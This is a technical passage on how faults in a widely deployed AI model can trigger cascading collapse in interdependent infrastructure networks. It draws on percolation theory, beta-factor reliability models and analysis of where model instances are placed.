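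A shared cause also affects how fast a collapse unfolds. According to Buldyrev and colleagues, the number of stages below the threshold grows in proportion to 1/√(p_c − p), so systems that barely cross it take longest to fail. Independent failures that cross the threshold in a large network nearly always cross it only slightly, but a fault in a widely used model can go far past it. In the stage-by-stage calculation, losing 40% of the pairs destroyed everything in fifteen stages. If the model runs 50% of the pairs and fails, the same formulas leave 39.8% of the nodes after one stage, 25.4% after two, 12.8% after three and none after four, so operators would have much less time to separate the networks.

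### Averaging over the initial damage

A cascade calculation with common-mode failure therefore needs a probability for each possible amount of damage. Let W(p) be the working share that the equation for two networks gives for a surviving share p. The average working share is the sum of W over all amounts of damage, each weighted by its probability. The probability of collapse is the probability that damage exceeds 1 − p_c, a threshold of 38.6% for k = 4.

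For a single model family on randomly scattered nodes, with a share ε of all nodes out of service for unrelated reasons, the sum has two terms:

average working share = (1 − π)·W(1 − ε) + π·W((1 − ε)(1 − aφ)).

The unrelated failures matter most for model families just below the limit. A fault in a model with a 35% share leaves 46% of the nodes working if nothing else has failed, about 39% if 4% of the nodes were already out, and none if 5.6% or more were.

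The analyst has to run each case through the cascade equation and then average the results, instead of averaging the inputs. Suppose a fault in the opening case is equally likely to have an activation fraction of 90% or 100%. The average, 95%, corresponds to initial damage of 38%, for which the equation predicts that 36.9% of the nodes survive. But the initial damage is never 38%. Half of the faults leave 43.5% of the nodes working, and the other half leave none.

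The average damage does set an upper limit on the odds of collapse. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the damage reaches 38.6% is at most the average damage divided by 38.6%. For an average of 4%, this limit is 10.4%, no matter how the failures are correlated. The model with a 40% share comes close to the limit because its failure does only slightly more damage than collapse requires, so it can fail more often than a model with a larger share for the same average damage.

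Below that limit, even the average damage and the correlation together don't determine the odds of collapse. Each pattern in the following table has average damage of 4% and a correlation of 0.375 between nodes.

| Pattern of damage | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| A model on 40% of nodes fails with probability 10% | 10% |
| The damage varies smoothly, following a beta distribution, a common choice for shares between 0 and 1 | 3.3% |
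| A model on 30% of nodes fails with probability 11.4%, and something that all nodes share fails with probability 0.57% | 0.57% |

An operator who had measured both figures precisely could still misjudge the risk by a factor of 17.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the corresponding result for AI models. Two groups can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair of models, yet differ in how often all their models fail together. In Chen's test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen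 attributes the gap to a lump of probability at the point where every model fails, which formulas built from pairwise correlations can't represent. A common-mode failure of AI instances produces this kind of lump.

Power engineers use similar formulas, called copulas, to combine the failure probabilities of single components into a joint distribution. In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) applied them to the outages that start a blackout, which earlier risk estimates commonly assumed were independent. They tested a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet, and a synthetic grid of 10,000 buses based on the geography of the western United States. As the correlation between nearby components rose, so did the risk of cascading failure and the contribution of events that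 begin with many simultaneous outages. This supports the general argument with grid models that are much closer to real infrastructure than random networks. But the correlation in these models depends on distance, as it would in a storm, whereas copies of an AI model can fail together anywhere. Given Chen's result, it is safer to represent a fault in a shared model as a separate event than to raise the correlation in a copula.

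### When a shared cause makes collapse rarer

Correlation raises the odds of collapse only if the average damage is below the threshold. Above it, independent failures bring the system down every time, while a shared cause leaves some periods in which little or nothing fails.

In sparse networks, even ordinary failure rates can exceed the collapse threshold. If nodes have an average of k = 2.6 links, two interdependent networks collapse when 5.6% of the node pairs fail (p_c = 0.944). Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in a given period. The damage is then always close to 10%, and the system collapses every time. If all the pairs instead run one model that fails with probability 10%, the system collapses in one period out of ten. In the other nine, 70.7% of the nodes stay connected, which is the same share as in an undamaged system this sparse.

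Reliability engineers know the same effect from simpler systems. If a system needs only one of its two pumps, independent failures are better, because both pumps rarely fail at once. If it needs both, failures on the same day are better, because the system is down once instead of twice. Two interdependent networks with k = 4 need 61.4% of their nodes, so they fall between these two cases.

This is a weak argument for using one model everywhere. The sparse system fails because it can't tolerate an ordinary failure rate, and adding links helps much more than synchronising the failures. With k = 4, 83.8% of the nodes still work after 10% fail independently.

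### The beta factor

Reliability engineers account for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which splits a unit's failure probability e into an independent part and a shared part that fails every unit in the group. The beta factor b is the shared part as a fraction of the total. Each unit fails independently with probability (1 − b) × e, and the whole group fails from the shared cause with probability b × e. When failures are rare, b is almost equal to the correlation r, because two units seldom fail together for any reason other than the shared one.

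*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Generic values of b are about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when units share their environment, design or maintenance. The paper tests values up to 50%, labeling 5% realistic, 20% poorly separated and 50% stressed.

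Suppose the group makes up the whole interdependent system, with k = 4, and each pair of nodes fails with probability 4% in a given period. With b = 5%, the chance of collapse is 5% of 4%, or one period in 500. With b = 10%, it is one in 250. Independent failures alone would almost never cause a collapse in a system of 10,000 pairs.

The best data on b come from nuclear power. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, analyse failures at US plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For components in general, about 2% of failure events in redundant pairs between 1997 and 2015 disabled both through a shared cause, half the figure for 1991 to 2005. In groups of four, only 0.25% disabled all four. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, b is about 1%. The highest values are for the screens that keep debris out of the cooling water. When extreme conditions clog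 these screens, 15% of the events in groups of two affect both. Shared-cause failures of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

These figures come from groups of a few machines at one site, and there are two reasons not to copy them for AI models. First, the share of events that disable the whole group falls steeply with group size in the nuclear data, but one faulty update can reach thousands of AI instances as easily as four. Second, AI instances share everything that raises b in hardware, starting with an identical design. Ma and Kvarfordt found that design was the most frequent link between components that failed together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs sampled from the same language model tend to fail in similar ways, and that this is also true of stronger models.

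Even so, b for a node that runs AI can be low, because it also depends on how often the node fails for other reasons. In the terms used here, and when failures are rare,

b ≈ πφ/(πφ + ε),

where ε is the chance that the node fails independently. With π = 10%, φ = 1 and ε = 4%, b is 71%. If the model is much more reliable, with π = 0.1%, b drops to 2.4%, which looks like a good value for a pump. The model can still bring down both networks if its share is above 38.6%. It just does so once in a thousand periods. An operator therefore needs to know the model share as well as b, since b bears on how often the shared fault occurs and the model share on what happens next.

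The beta factor treats every shared failure as total. Nuclear analysts now mostly use alpha-factor or multiple-Greek-letter models, as Ma notes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. These models have separate parameters for failures of two units, three units and so on. A cascade model can also represent partial shared failures by using a range of values for φ, each with its own probability.

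Engineers have also begun to apply the beta-factor split to AI agents. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) considers three language-model agents that answer the same request, with a majority vote to combine their answers. A shared failure defeats all three. Otherwise the remaining failures are independent, and the system fails if at least two agents do. If each agent fails 4% of the time and the vote itself never fails, this split gives the following results:

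| Shared part of each agent's failures (b) | System failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.78% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 4% |

Three agents with fully shared failures are no better than one, so a substation that runs three copies of the same model gains little protection against the model's own flaws. Faults in the voting step also set a minimum failure rate that extra agents can't lower. *More Agents, More Reliable?* assumes a range of values for b and doesn't measure it, and b hasn't been measured for AI in infrastructure either.

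### Networks small enough for luck to matter

So far the calculation has assumed that a given amount of random damage always has the same effect, which is accurate for very large networks. In smaller ones, the same number of failures can do very different harm, depending on which nodes fail. In Bianconi's eight-node example, removing one pair of nodes leaves the other six connected, while removing a different pair breaks the network into single nodes. Bianconi also shows that these differences matter less as networks grow, because the probability of an atypical outcome falls exponentially with the number of nodes, but the probability of a common-mode failure doesn't depend on the number of nodes.

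Many real systems are small enough that the outcome depends noticeably on which nodes happen to fail. Coghi, Radicchi and Bianconi (2018), in *Controlling the uncertain response of real multiplex networks to random damage*, studied pairs of interdependent networks with 73 to 557 nodes, including the route networks of pairs of US airlines. In the airline networks, the nodes are airports, and an airport counts as working only if it belongs to the mutual giant component of both airlines' networks. They simulated a million random damage patterns for each system at each value of p.

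American and United share 73 airports in the data. When each airport had a 40% chance of surviving the initial damage, the two most likely outcomes were a connected core of about 27% of the airports and no core at all, and they were equally likely. The average core size did not show this split, because it declined smoothly as the chance of survival fell. Coghi and colleagues conclude that the average makes a system look less fragile than it is, while the most likely outcome makes it look more fragile. In artificial networks with k = 5, the gap between the two measures remained significant up to several thousand nodes.

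They also split the variance of the final outcome into two parts:

variance of the working share = χ(1 − 1/N) + c/N,

where χ is the average covariance between the final states of two nodes and c is the average variance of a single node's final state. This has the same structure as the formula for the initial damage, but it describes the end of the cascade. Coghi and colleagues assume that the initial failures are independent, so the covariance in their results comes entirely from the network, in which nodes stay connected together or drop out together. It is highest near the threshold. A shared AI model adds covariance before the cascade begins.

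One calculation can include both effects. For a small network, the analyst replaces the sharp threshold with a simulated estimate of the chance of collapse at each amount of damage, then averages that chance over the distribution of damage. In the opening case with only 100 pairs, losing 40 pairs is close enough to the 38.6% threshold that some patterns of loss would leave a working core, which would put the chance of collapse below 10%. With a model share of 35%, a fault that a large system would survive would sometimes destroy a small one.

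A fault in a shared model is also easier to study than random damage because it hits the same nodes each time. In *Fluctuations in percolation of sparse complex networks*, Bianconi (2017) compares two rounds of damage to the same network and examines how many nodes end up in the giant component in one round but not the other. This number peaks when an intermediate share of nodes survives, which is where the network's response is hardest to predict. The position of the peak shifts if the two rounds tend to hit the same nodes. Successive faults that disable every instance of a model family are the extreme case because, if nothing else has failed, both rounds leave exactly the same nodes working. An operator who knows where the instances run can therefore remove those nodes from a map of the real network and calculate the outcome before any fault occurs.

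## How the position of the instances changes the damage

Faults that disable the same number of nodes can do very different damage, depending on which nodes the model family runs. In two interdependent networks with k = 4, a fault that disables 35% of the node pairs leaves 46% of the nodes working if the instances are at randomly scattered nodes. If the instances tend to be at well-connected nodes, a fault of the same size brings both networks down.

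Network scientists have studied several ways of choosing the nodes that fail first. The review *Network Properties for Robust Multilayer Infrastructure Systems* (2021) separates random removal from removal that favours well-connected nodes, nodes with dependency links, or groups of neighbouring nodes. The literature calls these removals "attacks" because the studies usually concern sabotage or earthquakes. When a faulty AI model causes the first failures, whoever decided where to install it has already selected the nodes, without any sabotage.

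### Scattered instances

When a family's instances are at randomly chosen nodes, their failure does the same damage as removing that many nodes at random, because every set of nodes of that size was equally likely to receive the model. This also holds when only some instances fail, as long as which ones fail doesn't depend on their position, because the failed instances are then a random subset of a random set.

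Independent failures and a shared fault still differ slightly in how many pairs they disable. If 10,000 pairs each fail independently with probability 40%, the number of failures has a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of about 49, whereas a fault that disables every instance of a model on 4,000 pairs disables exactly 4,000. This difference matters only very close to the threshold.

The equivalence holds only if whether a node runs the model is independent of its links, its partner in the other network and its neighbours. A deployment can break each of these conditions separately, and the results differ.

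### Instances on well-connected nodes

Let m be the number of links of a particular node, while k remains the average. Let D_m be the share of nodes that have m links, and r_m the chance that such a node runs the model. A fault with activation fraction φ leaves a node with m links working with probability

q_m = 1 − φr_m.

Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility*, solved the resulting problem exactly for large random networks with any distribution of links. Follow a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. That node has m links with probability mD_m/k, because a node with many links is at the end of many of them. The link leads into the giant component if the node works and at least one of its other m − 1 links also leads there. If u is the chance that a link does not lead into the giant component, then

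1 − u = Σ (mD_m/k) q_m (1 − u^(m−1)),

where the sum runs over all values of m. Solving this for u gives the share of nodes in the giant component:

P = Σ D_m q_m (1 − u^m).

A giant component exists only if

Σ m(m − 1) D_m q_m > k.

In this last sum, each working node has a weight of m(m − 1), which is 2 for a node with two links and 380 for a node with twenty. Losing a few hubs (nodes with far more links than average) can therefore reduce the sum more than losing many ordinary nodes.

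Callaway and colleagues applied the method to networks in which the number of nodes with m links falls off as a power of m, as it roughly does on the internet. With an exponent of 2.5 and few nodes with more than 100 links, more than 80% of the nodes can be removed at random without destroying the giant component. With an exponent of 2.7, removing the best-connected 1% is enough to destroy it. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) calls such networks "robust-yet-fragile".

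Earlier researchers had disagreed about this fragility. Some emphasized that an attacker has to remove only a tiny share of the nodes, and others that the attacker has to remove nearly all the hubs. Callaway and colleagues showed that both descriptions fit the same data, because the best-connected 1% of nodes in their example includes every node with more than ten links. An inventory that recorded only model shares would list a model family running on those nodes as 1% of the network.

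For interdependent networks, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, found a way to turn targeted removal into random removal from a different network. In their model nodes fail one after another, and a node's chance of being next is proportional to m^α. Setting α = 0 gives random removal, a very large α removes nodes strictly in order of their links, and a negative α spares the hubs. The simplest case to solve is α = 1, where a node with twice as many links is twice as likely to be next. A node with m links then survives with probability f^m, so for a family-wide fault with φ = 1 the chance of running the model is

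r_m = 1 − f^m.

The number f depends on the total share that survives. In a random network of the Erdős–Rényi type, f = 1 + ln(p)/k.

The mapping takes three steps:

1. Before anyone deletes the links to failed nodes, the survivors have kf links on average, which is less than k because the losses fell mostly on well-connected nodes.
2. Each of those links leads to another survivor with probability pf. After deletion, the survivors have kpf² links on average.
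3. Random removal of the same share from a random network with mean degree kf² would leave exactly this network behind.

Degree-biased removal is thus equivalent to random removal from a sparser network, and the known formulas apply once kf² replaces k. Huang and colleagues consider the case where both networks lose a share 1 − p, independently of each other. A pair survives only if both its nodes do, which has probability p², so the threshold is

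kp²f² = 2.4554.

When nodes have four links on average (k = 4), random removal (f = 1) collapses the networks once 21.7% of the nodes in each have failed. Degree-biased removal, in which nodes with more links are more likely to fail, collapses them at 17.7%. At that threshold f is 0.951, which corresponds to a model that runs 5% of the nodes with one link, 18% of those with four and 39% of those with ten.

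Huang and colleagues print the threshold formula without the square on f, which would give 19.4%. But the equations they derive it from contain f², as do two later papers, *Percolation of partially interdependent networks under targeted attack* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2011) and *Robustness of network of networks under targeted attack* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2013).

Independent losses in the two networks rarely hit the same pair, whereas in the opening case one model disables whole pairs. (How far the failures in two networks overlap is the main question when one model runs in both.) If whole pairs fail, and the model favours nodes with many links in network A, the mapping changes A and leaves B as it was:

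P = p(1 − e^(−kf²P))(1 − e^(−kP)).

For k = 4, the two networks collapse when 31.8% of the pairs fail if the instances are degree-biased, compared with 38.6% if they are scattered. A family with a 35% share therefore brings the networks down if it is degree-biased, but not if it is scattered.

The gap is fairly small because a random network has hardly any hubs. When k = 4, only 0.3% of its nodes have more than ten links. Huang and colleagues found that the threshold is much more sensitive to α in networks with a broader distribution of links. An example is a two-group network of the kind studied by Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2015) in *How degree distribution broadness influences network robustness*, where 90% of the nodes have two links on average and the other 10% have 22, so the mean degree is still 4. The table gives the share of nodes whose failure causes collapse according to these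 formulas. In the interdependent case, the share is of pairs, and the bias follows the links in one of the two networks.

| Network (k = 4) | Scattered instances | Degree-biased instances (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, links spread evenly | 75% | 59% |
| One network with hubs | 92% | 31% |
| Two interdependent networks, links spread evenly | 39% | 32% |
| Two interdependent networks with hubs | 31% | 9% |

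The hubs are 10% of the nodes but hold 55% of the link ends. Under random removal, most hubs survive and keep a single network connected. Under degree-biased removal, they fail much more often than other nodes, and their links are lost too. In the interdependent pair, hubs are a weakness even under random removal, as Buldyrev and colleagues found.

Keeping the model away from hubs therefore protects the system only partly. Huang and colleagues calculated what happens when nodes fail strictly in order from least to most connected, in networks with a power-law distribution (exponent 2.8, k = 4). A single such network keeps a giant component until practically every node has failed. An interdependent pair collapses once about 54% of nodes have failed, because the failure of a minor node in one network can disable a hub in the other.

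The position of the instances stops mattering in sparse systems. Dong and colleagues showed in 2013 that a single failure destroys two interdependent random networks if they have fewer than 2.4554 links per node on average, and that this limit does not depend on α.

These formulas describe the typical network with a given distribution of links. An operator with a map of the real network can instead use message passing, which Artime and colleagues review. The operator gives each node its own chance of surviving, 1 − φ if it runs the model and 1 if it does not, then repeatedly calculates the chance that each link leads into the giant component until the values settle. Artime and colleagues report that this method often estimates the threshold and the giant component of a specific network better than formulas based only on the distribution of links.

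### Instances where two infrastructures meet

In many real systems, only a share q of the nodes in each network have a dependency link to a node in another network. An AI model might run mainly at these linked nodes, for instance because it coordinates the power grid with the communication network. That looks like the worst place for a shared fault, since every failed instance immediately disables a second node in another network.

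Zhou and Bashan (2019), in *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks*, tested this intuition on pairs of random networks with k = 4 and 300,000 nodes each. They removed a share of the nodes from network A only, choosing them in three ways. A "dependency-first" attack removes nodes with dependency links before any others, a "dependency-last" attack removes them only when no other nodes remain, and a random attack removes nodes regardless of whether they have dependency links. They varied q and recorded how many nodes had to fail before A lost its giant component.

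Dependency-first removal turned out to be the least effective way to make A collapse whenever q was below about 0.79. Their equations give these values for the share of A's nodes that has to fail:

| Share of nodes with a dependency link (q) | Dependency-first | Random | Dependency-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| 90% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

This happens because failed nodes lose their dependency links, and a cascade between the networks needs those links. Suppose q is 60% and 30% of the nodes in A fail. After a random attack, 60% of the surviving nodes in A still have a partner. After a dependency-first attack only 43% do, and after a dependency-last attack 86% do. If the attack removes every dependent node, the two networks no longer affect each other and no further cascade is possible. The rest of A then behaves like a single network, which explains the 75% in the table.

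Above q ≈ 0.79 the order reverses. When 90% of the nodes have partners and 43% of A's nodes fail dependency-first, 82% of the survivors still have a partner. The extra first-round damage then causes larger losses in later rounds, and too many dependency links remain for the cascade to die out. The differences are small at this level of coupling, and they vanish at q = 1, where every node has a partner and all three attacks are the same.

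Placing the model at the gateways makes total collapse harder to reach. It also makes moderate faults more damaging, as intuition suggests. With q = 60% and 30% of A's nodes failing, A keeps about 62% of its nodes whether the attack is random or dependency-first. Network B keeps 75% after a random attack but only 62% after a dependency-first one, because all the failed nodes in A had partners in B.

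The protective effect also depends on the failed node being gone. If a faulty AI model at a gateway keeps running and passes wrong commands to the other network, the dependency link still carries damage.

### Instances in one neighbourhood

When a regional utility uses one AI model throughout its territory, the instances are next to one another in the network. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Percolation of localized attack on complex networks*, model the failure of such a group by removing a random node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until a given share of the nodes is gone. The removed nodes form a hole in the network.

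Localised removal has two opposing effects. It spreads along links, so it reaches hubs more often than random removal does, which makes the damage worse. But many links of the removed nodes lead to other removed nodes, so only the links at the edge of the removed region affect the rest of the network. In Erdős–Rényi networks the two effects cancel exactly, and localised removal has the same threshold as random removal, 1/k. Yuan and colleagues show that this also holds for two interdependent random networks, so a localised failure in the opening case must still remove 38.6% of the pairs to cause collapse.

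In networks where every node has the same number of links, there are no hubs, so only the second effect remains. With four links per node, destroying the giant component takes the random removal of 67% of the nodes or the localised removal of 89%. Localised removal can do more damage than random removal when link numbers vary widely. Yuan and colleagues compared networks whose link numbers follow a bell curve and found that this happens roughly where the variance of the link numbers exceeds their mean. For the two-group network with hubs described above, their equations give thresholds of 35% for localised removal, 92% for random removal and 31% for degree-biased removal, so a family that occupies one neighbourhood of such a network is almost as dangerous as one that favours its hubs.

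These networks have neighbours but no geography, since any two nodes can have a link however far apart they are. Power lines and water mains mostly connect places that are close together, and this changes the result completely. Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2013), in *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*, placed two square lattices on the same map and gave each node a partner within a distance r. They thinned the lattices to a lower mean degree and then removed all nodes of one lattice inside a circle. Depending on r and the mean degree, they found three kinds of behaviour:

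- In a stable system the damage stays local, however large the circle (as long as it does not cover a fixed share of the whole system).
- An unstable system collapses without any circle at all.
- In a metastable system a small circle does little further damage, but one above a critical radius grows until it has destroyed both networks.

The critical radius does not depend on the size of the system. In a large enough network, disabling a circle that contains a vanishing share of the nodes is therefore enough to cause collapse, whereas random removal has to disable a fixed share. Berezin and colleagues compare this to supercooled water, which stays liquid until something triggers freezing.

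The hole grows because the partners of the removed nodes all lie within a distance r of it. Their failure thins out a ring around the hole, and if the ring is wide enough, pieces of it break off and their partners' failure thins out the next ring. If r were unlimited, the same number of secondary failures would spread over the whole map and do little damage anywhere. If r were zero, each partner would lie inside the hole, so nothing outside would fail. Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2015) report in *Localized attacks on spatially embedded networks with dependencies*, the published version of this work, that a localised attack can do substantially more damage than a random one of the same size.

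Vaknin, Danziger and Havlin (2017), in *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks*, argue that real dependency links are often shorter than the links inside a network, because a communication station draws power from the nearest substation. In their model each node needs a connection in two networks at once, and the links have a typical length ζ. An area with a radius of about 9ζ then behaves much like a pair of interdependent random networks, and a hole that destroys this area goes on to destroy its surroundings. The critical radius r_c follows from the random threshold:

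(r_c/9ζ)² ≈ 1 − 2.4554/k.

In one of their simulations, the map had 4,000 by 4,000 nodes, with k = 2.5 and ζ = 50. Failures spread to the edges of the map from a hole with a radius of 69, slightly above the critical size. The hole contained about 15,000 nodes, or 0.09% of the total. Scattered failures would have to disable 1.8% of the nodes, about nineteen times as many, according to the formula for random networks. The mean degree in this example is just above the limit of 2.4554, and better-connected networks need larger holes. Berezin and colleagues still expect power grids to be vulnerable, because studies of real grids find mean degrees of around 3.

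*Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* (2023) reports the same behaviour in systems without dependency links, where a node fails when it has too few working neighbours, and again finds that the size of the critical hole stays the same as the system grows. The evidence so far comes from simulations and theory. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, propose testing for the behaviour in layered superconductors by heating a small spot, because nobody had yet explored dependency links of intermediate range in a physical experiment.

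For a system of this kind, a model family's national share is a poor measure of the risk. A family with a national share of 1% could exceed the critical size if all its instances were in one district. They would probably not have to fill the district. If an area of radius 9ζ behaves like a pair of random networks, it should collapse once the failed instances make up a share 1 − 2.4554/k of its nodes, wherever in the area they are.

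### Which pattern a deployment resembles

The right damage model depends on how operators choose sites. If thousands of small owners each pick a supplier for their own equipment, and large and small sites choose alike, the instances are scattered and random removal is the right model. If operators automate their busiest sites first because the savings are largest there, or if one maker's software runs most of a network's central routers, r_m rises with m, and Huang and colleagues' mapping is a better starting point. If operators buy by territory, the failure is localised. The failure of a model bought to coordinate two infrastructures comes closest to a dependency-first attack, as long as its instances stop working when they fail.

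The trigger of a fault can also determine which instances fail. A model may run at nodes scattered across a country and have a latent flaw that only extreme heat exposes. During a regional heat wave, only the instances in that region fail, so the failure is localised even though the deployment is not. A bad update that reaches every instance of the same model is equivalent to random removal. A single model family may therefore need a separate calculation for each kind of fault the operator considers plausible.

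An inventory of the instances can make much of this predictable, because it shows how many links the nodes with the model have, how many of them have partners in another network and how closely they cluster on the map. Even small differences are worth recording. In the degree-biased version of the opening case, the nodes that run the model average 4.8 links at the point of collapse, against 4.0 for all nodes, and this difference lowers the share at which both networks collapse from 38.6% to 31.8%.

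## One model running in several infrastructures

The same AI model can run in a power grid and in the communication network that the grid relies on. A fault in the model then stops nodes in both networks at once, before any failure has spread through a dependency link. Empirical evidence on AI failures that cross between infrastructures is sparse, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure. Estimates of the damage therefore have to come from cascade models.

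The original two-network model, from Buldyrev and colleagues, is easy to misuse here because it starts with damage to only one network. Suppose an AI model runs 25% of the nodes in each network and k = 4. An analyst who enters 25% as the initial damage gets a working share of 63.7%, but the correct result is total collapse if the operators chose their sites independently.

### Counting pairs instead of nodes

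When every node has one partner in the other network, a pair works only if both of its nodes do. The initial damage is therefore the share of pairs in which at least one node fails. Let a_A and a_B be the model's shares of the two networks, and a_AB the share of pairs in which it runs both partners. Adding a_A and a_B counts those pairs twice, so they have to come off once. After a fault that disables every instance, the surviving share is

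p = 1 − a_A − a_B + a_AB.

This value goes into the equation for two networks, provided that the affected pairs are scattered at random.

If the model has the same share, a, of both networks, there are three simple placements:

- The model always runs both partners of a pair. Then a_AB = a and p = 1 − a.
- The two networks place it independently. Then a_AB = a² and p = (1 − a)².
- The model never runs both partners. Then a_AB = 0 and p = 1 − 2a.

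With k = 4, both networks collapse when p falls below 0.614. The model share at which this happens is 38.6% in the first placement, 21.7% in the second (the random version of the simultaneous attack that Huang and colleagues solved) and 19.3% in the third. Below these limits the placements also differ in how much of the system still works after a fault:

| Model share in each network | Always both partners | Independent | Never both partners |
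|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 70.9% | 43.5% | 0 |
| 30% | 55.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The damage is mildest when the same model runs both nodes in a pair. If a substation stops, its communication node would have stopped anyway, so the second failure does no extra harm. When the model runs only one node in a pair, its failure also takes down a healthy partner.

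The model can run a different share of the nodes in each network. If it runs 30% of the power nodes and 10% of the communication nodes, p is 0.7 when all its communication nodes are paired with power nodes it also runs, and 0.6 when none are. In the first case 55.8% of the nodes keep working, and in the second none do. Each operator can count its own instances, but needs the other's list of sites to work out a_AB.

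Doubling up helps less if the fault disables only some of the instances. Suppose partners fail independently of each other once the fault occurs, each with a probability equal to the activation fraction φ. Then

p = 1 − φa_A − φa_B + φ²a_AB.

If the model runs both partners in 40% of the pairs, with a separate instance for each partner, the networks collapse at φ = 81.4%. With one instance per pair, they collapse at φ = 96.5%. The threshold is lower with separate instances because the fault has two chances to break each pair.

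### When only some nodes have a partner

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) showed mathematically in *Interdependent networks* that the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly if few enough nodes have a partner. For two random networks with equal mean degrees, the review *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (Boccaletti, Bianconi and colleagues, 2014) puts the threshold at one node in three having a partner.

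Doubling up might stop being the mildest case under partial dependence, since Zhou and Bashan showed that destroying nodes with partners can protect a system by cutting the ties between its networks. The equation for partly dependent networks makes it possible to check. Let c be the share of nodes that survive the fault together with their partners, and s the share that survive and never had a partner. If the networks are alike,

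P = c(1 − e^(−kP))² + s(1 − e^(−kP)).

A node needs a link to the giant component in its own network and, if it has a partner, in the partner's network too.

When the model runs both partners in a pair, moving its two instances elsewhere lowers P. If they go to two different pairs, the fault destroys one more pair than before. If they go to nodes without partners, the original pair survives, but each network loses an unpaired node, which was more likely to keep working than a paired one. Having the model run both partners therefore remains the mildest placement, as long as there are enough pairs to hold all the instances.

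The order of the other placements does change. The table shows the share of nodes still working when k = 4 and 60% of the nodes in each network have a partner.

| Where the instances are | Model share 20% | Model share 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners of the same pairs | 73.9% | 49.2% |
| Random nodes, chosen independently in each network | 61.3% | 18% |
| One partner per pair, then unpaired nodes | 49.2% | 9.4% |
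| Only nodes without a partner | 72.5% | 0 |

Keeping the model off every node that links the two infrastructures works almost as well as doubling up when the model runs on 20% of nodes, but it is the worst choice at 40%. The fault then removes every node that could have worked alone, and the remaining nodes all depend on nodes in the other infrastructure. Those remaining nodes are 60% of the total, just below the 61.4% that a fully interdependent pair needs to keep working.

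### When one partner is the backup

The ranking depends on the assumption that a pair needs both of its nodes. *Enhanced robustness of single-layer networks with redundant dependencies* (2020) calls the dependency rules in most early work too restrictive for systems that turn out less fragile than predicted. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) distinguishes "AND" dependence, where a node needs all of its supports, from "OR" dependence, where one is enough. It also covers rules in between, such as one where a node can lose one support but not two.

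Suppose each node pair in the opening case has a main controller and a standby, and one AI model runs 40% of the main controllers and 40% of the standbys. A site stops only if both units fail, so the initial damage is a_AB alone.

| Where the model runs | Pairs that stop at once | Nodes working after the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Main and standby at the same sites | 40% | 0 |
| Main and standby placed independently | 16% | 76.2% |
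| Never main and standby at the same site | 0 | 95.7% |

Here, as with two pumps of which a system needs only one, running the same model in both units is the worst case, and a rule against it removes the problem. An operator therefore has to know what a link between two units represents before deciding whether they should run the same model.

Backups can also stop failures from passing between networks. In *Avoiding catastrophic failure in correlated networks of networks*, Reis, Hu and colleagues (2014) contrast a data node that shuts down without mains power with a printer that can also draw power through a USB cable. In their redundant mode, which the printer illustrates, a node fails only if it loses contact with the giant components of both networks, and no cascade can occur. But Reis and colleagues remove nodes at random from both networks. If main and standby units run the same AI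 model, a fault removes both sources of support at the same sites, which random removal rarely does.

### Three or more infrastructures

Now suppose that M networks depend on one another, and that each site has one node in every network. Gao and colleagues have already supplied the equation, with M as the exponent:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^M.

If the model runs either all the nodes at a site or none, p is 1 − a. If the networks choose their sites independently, a site survives only when all M of its nodes do, so p is (1 − a)^M. If the model never runs two nodes at the same site, p is 1 − Ma. Cellai, Dorogovtsev and Bianconi (2016), in *Message passing theory for percolation models on multiplex networks with link overlap*, give the threshold for three networks as kp_c = 3.0891, compared with 2.4554 for two. Solving the equation for larger M as well gives these model shares at which everything collapses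 when k = 4:

| Number of networks | All nodes at the same sites | Independent | Never two at a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6% | 21.7% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 22.8% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With each extra network, the system tolerates the loss of fewer sites, and scattered instances of the model reach more sites. Five networks with four links per node are close to failing even without an AI fault, because a single failure destroys them below about 3.8 links per node.

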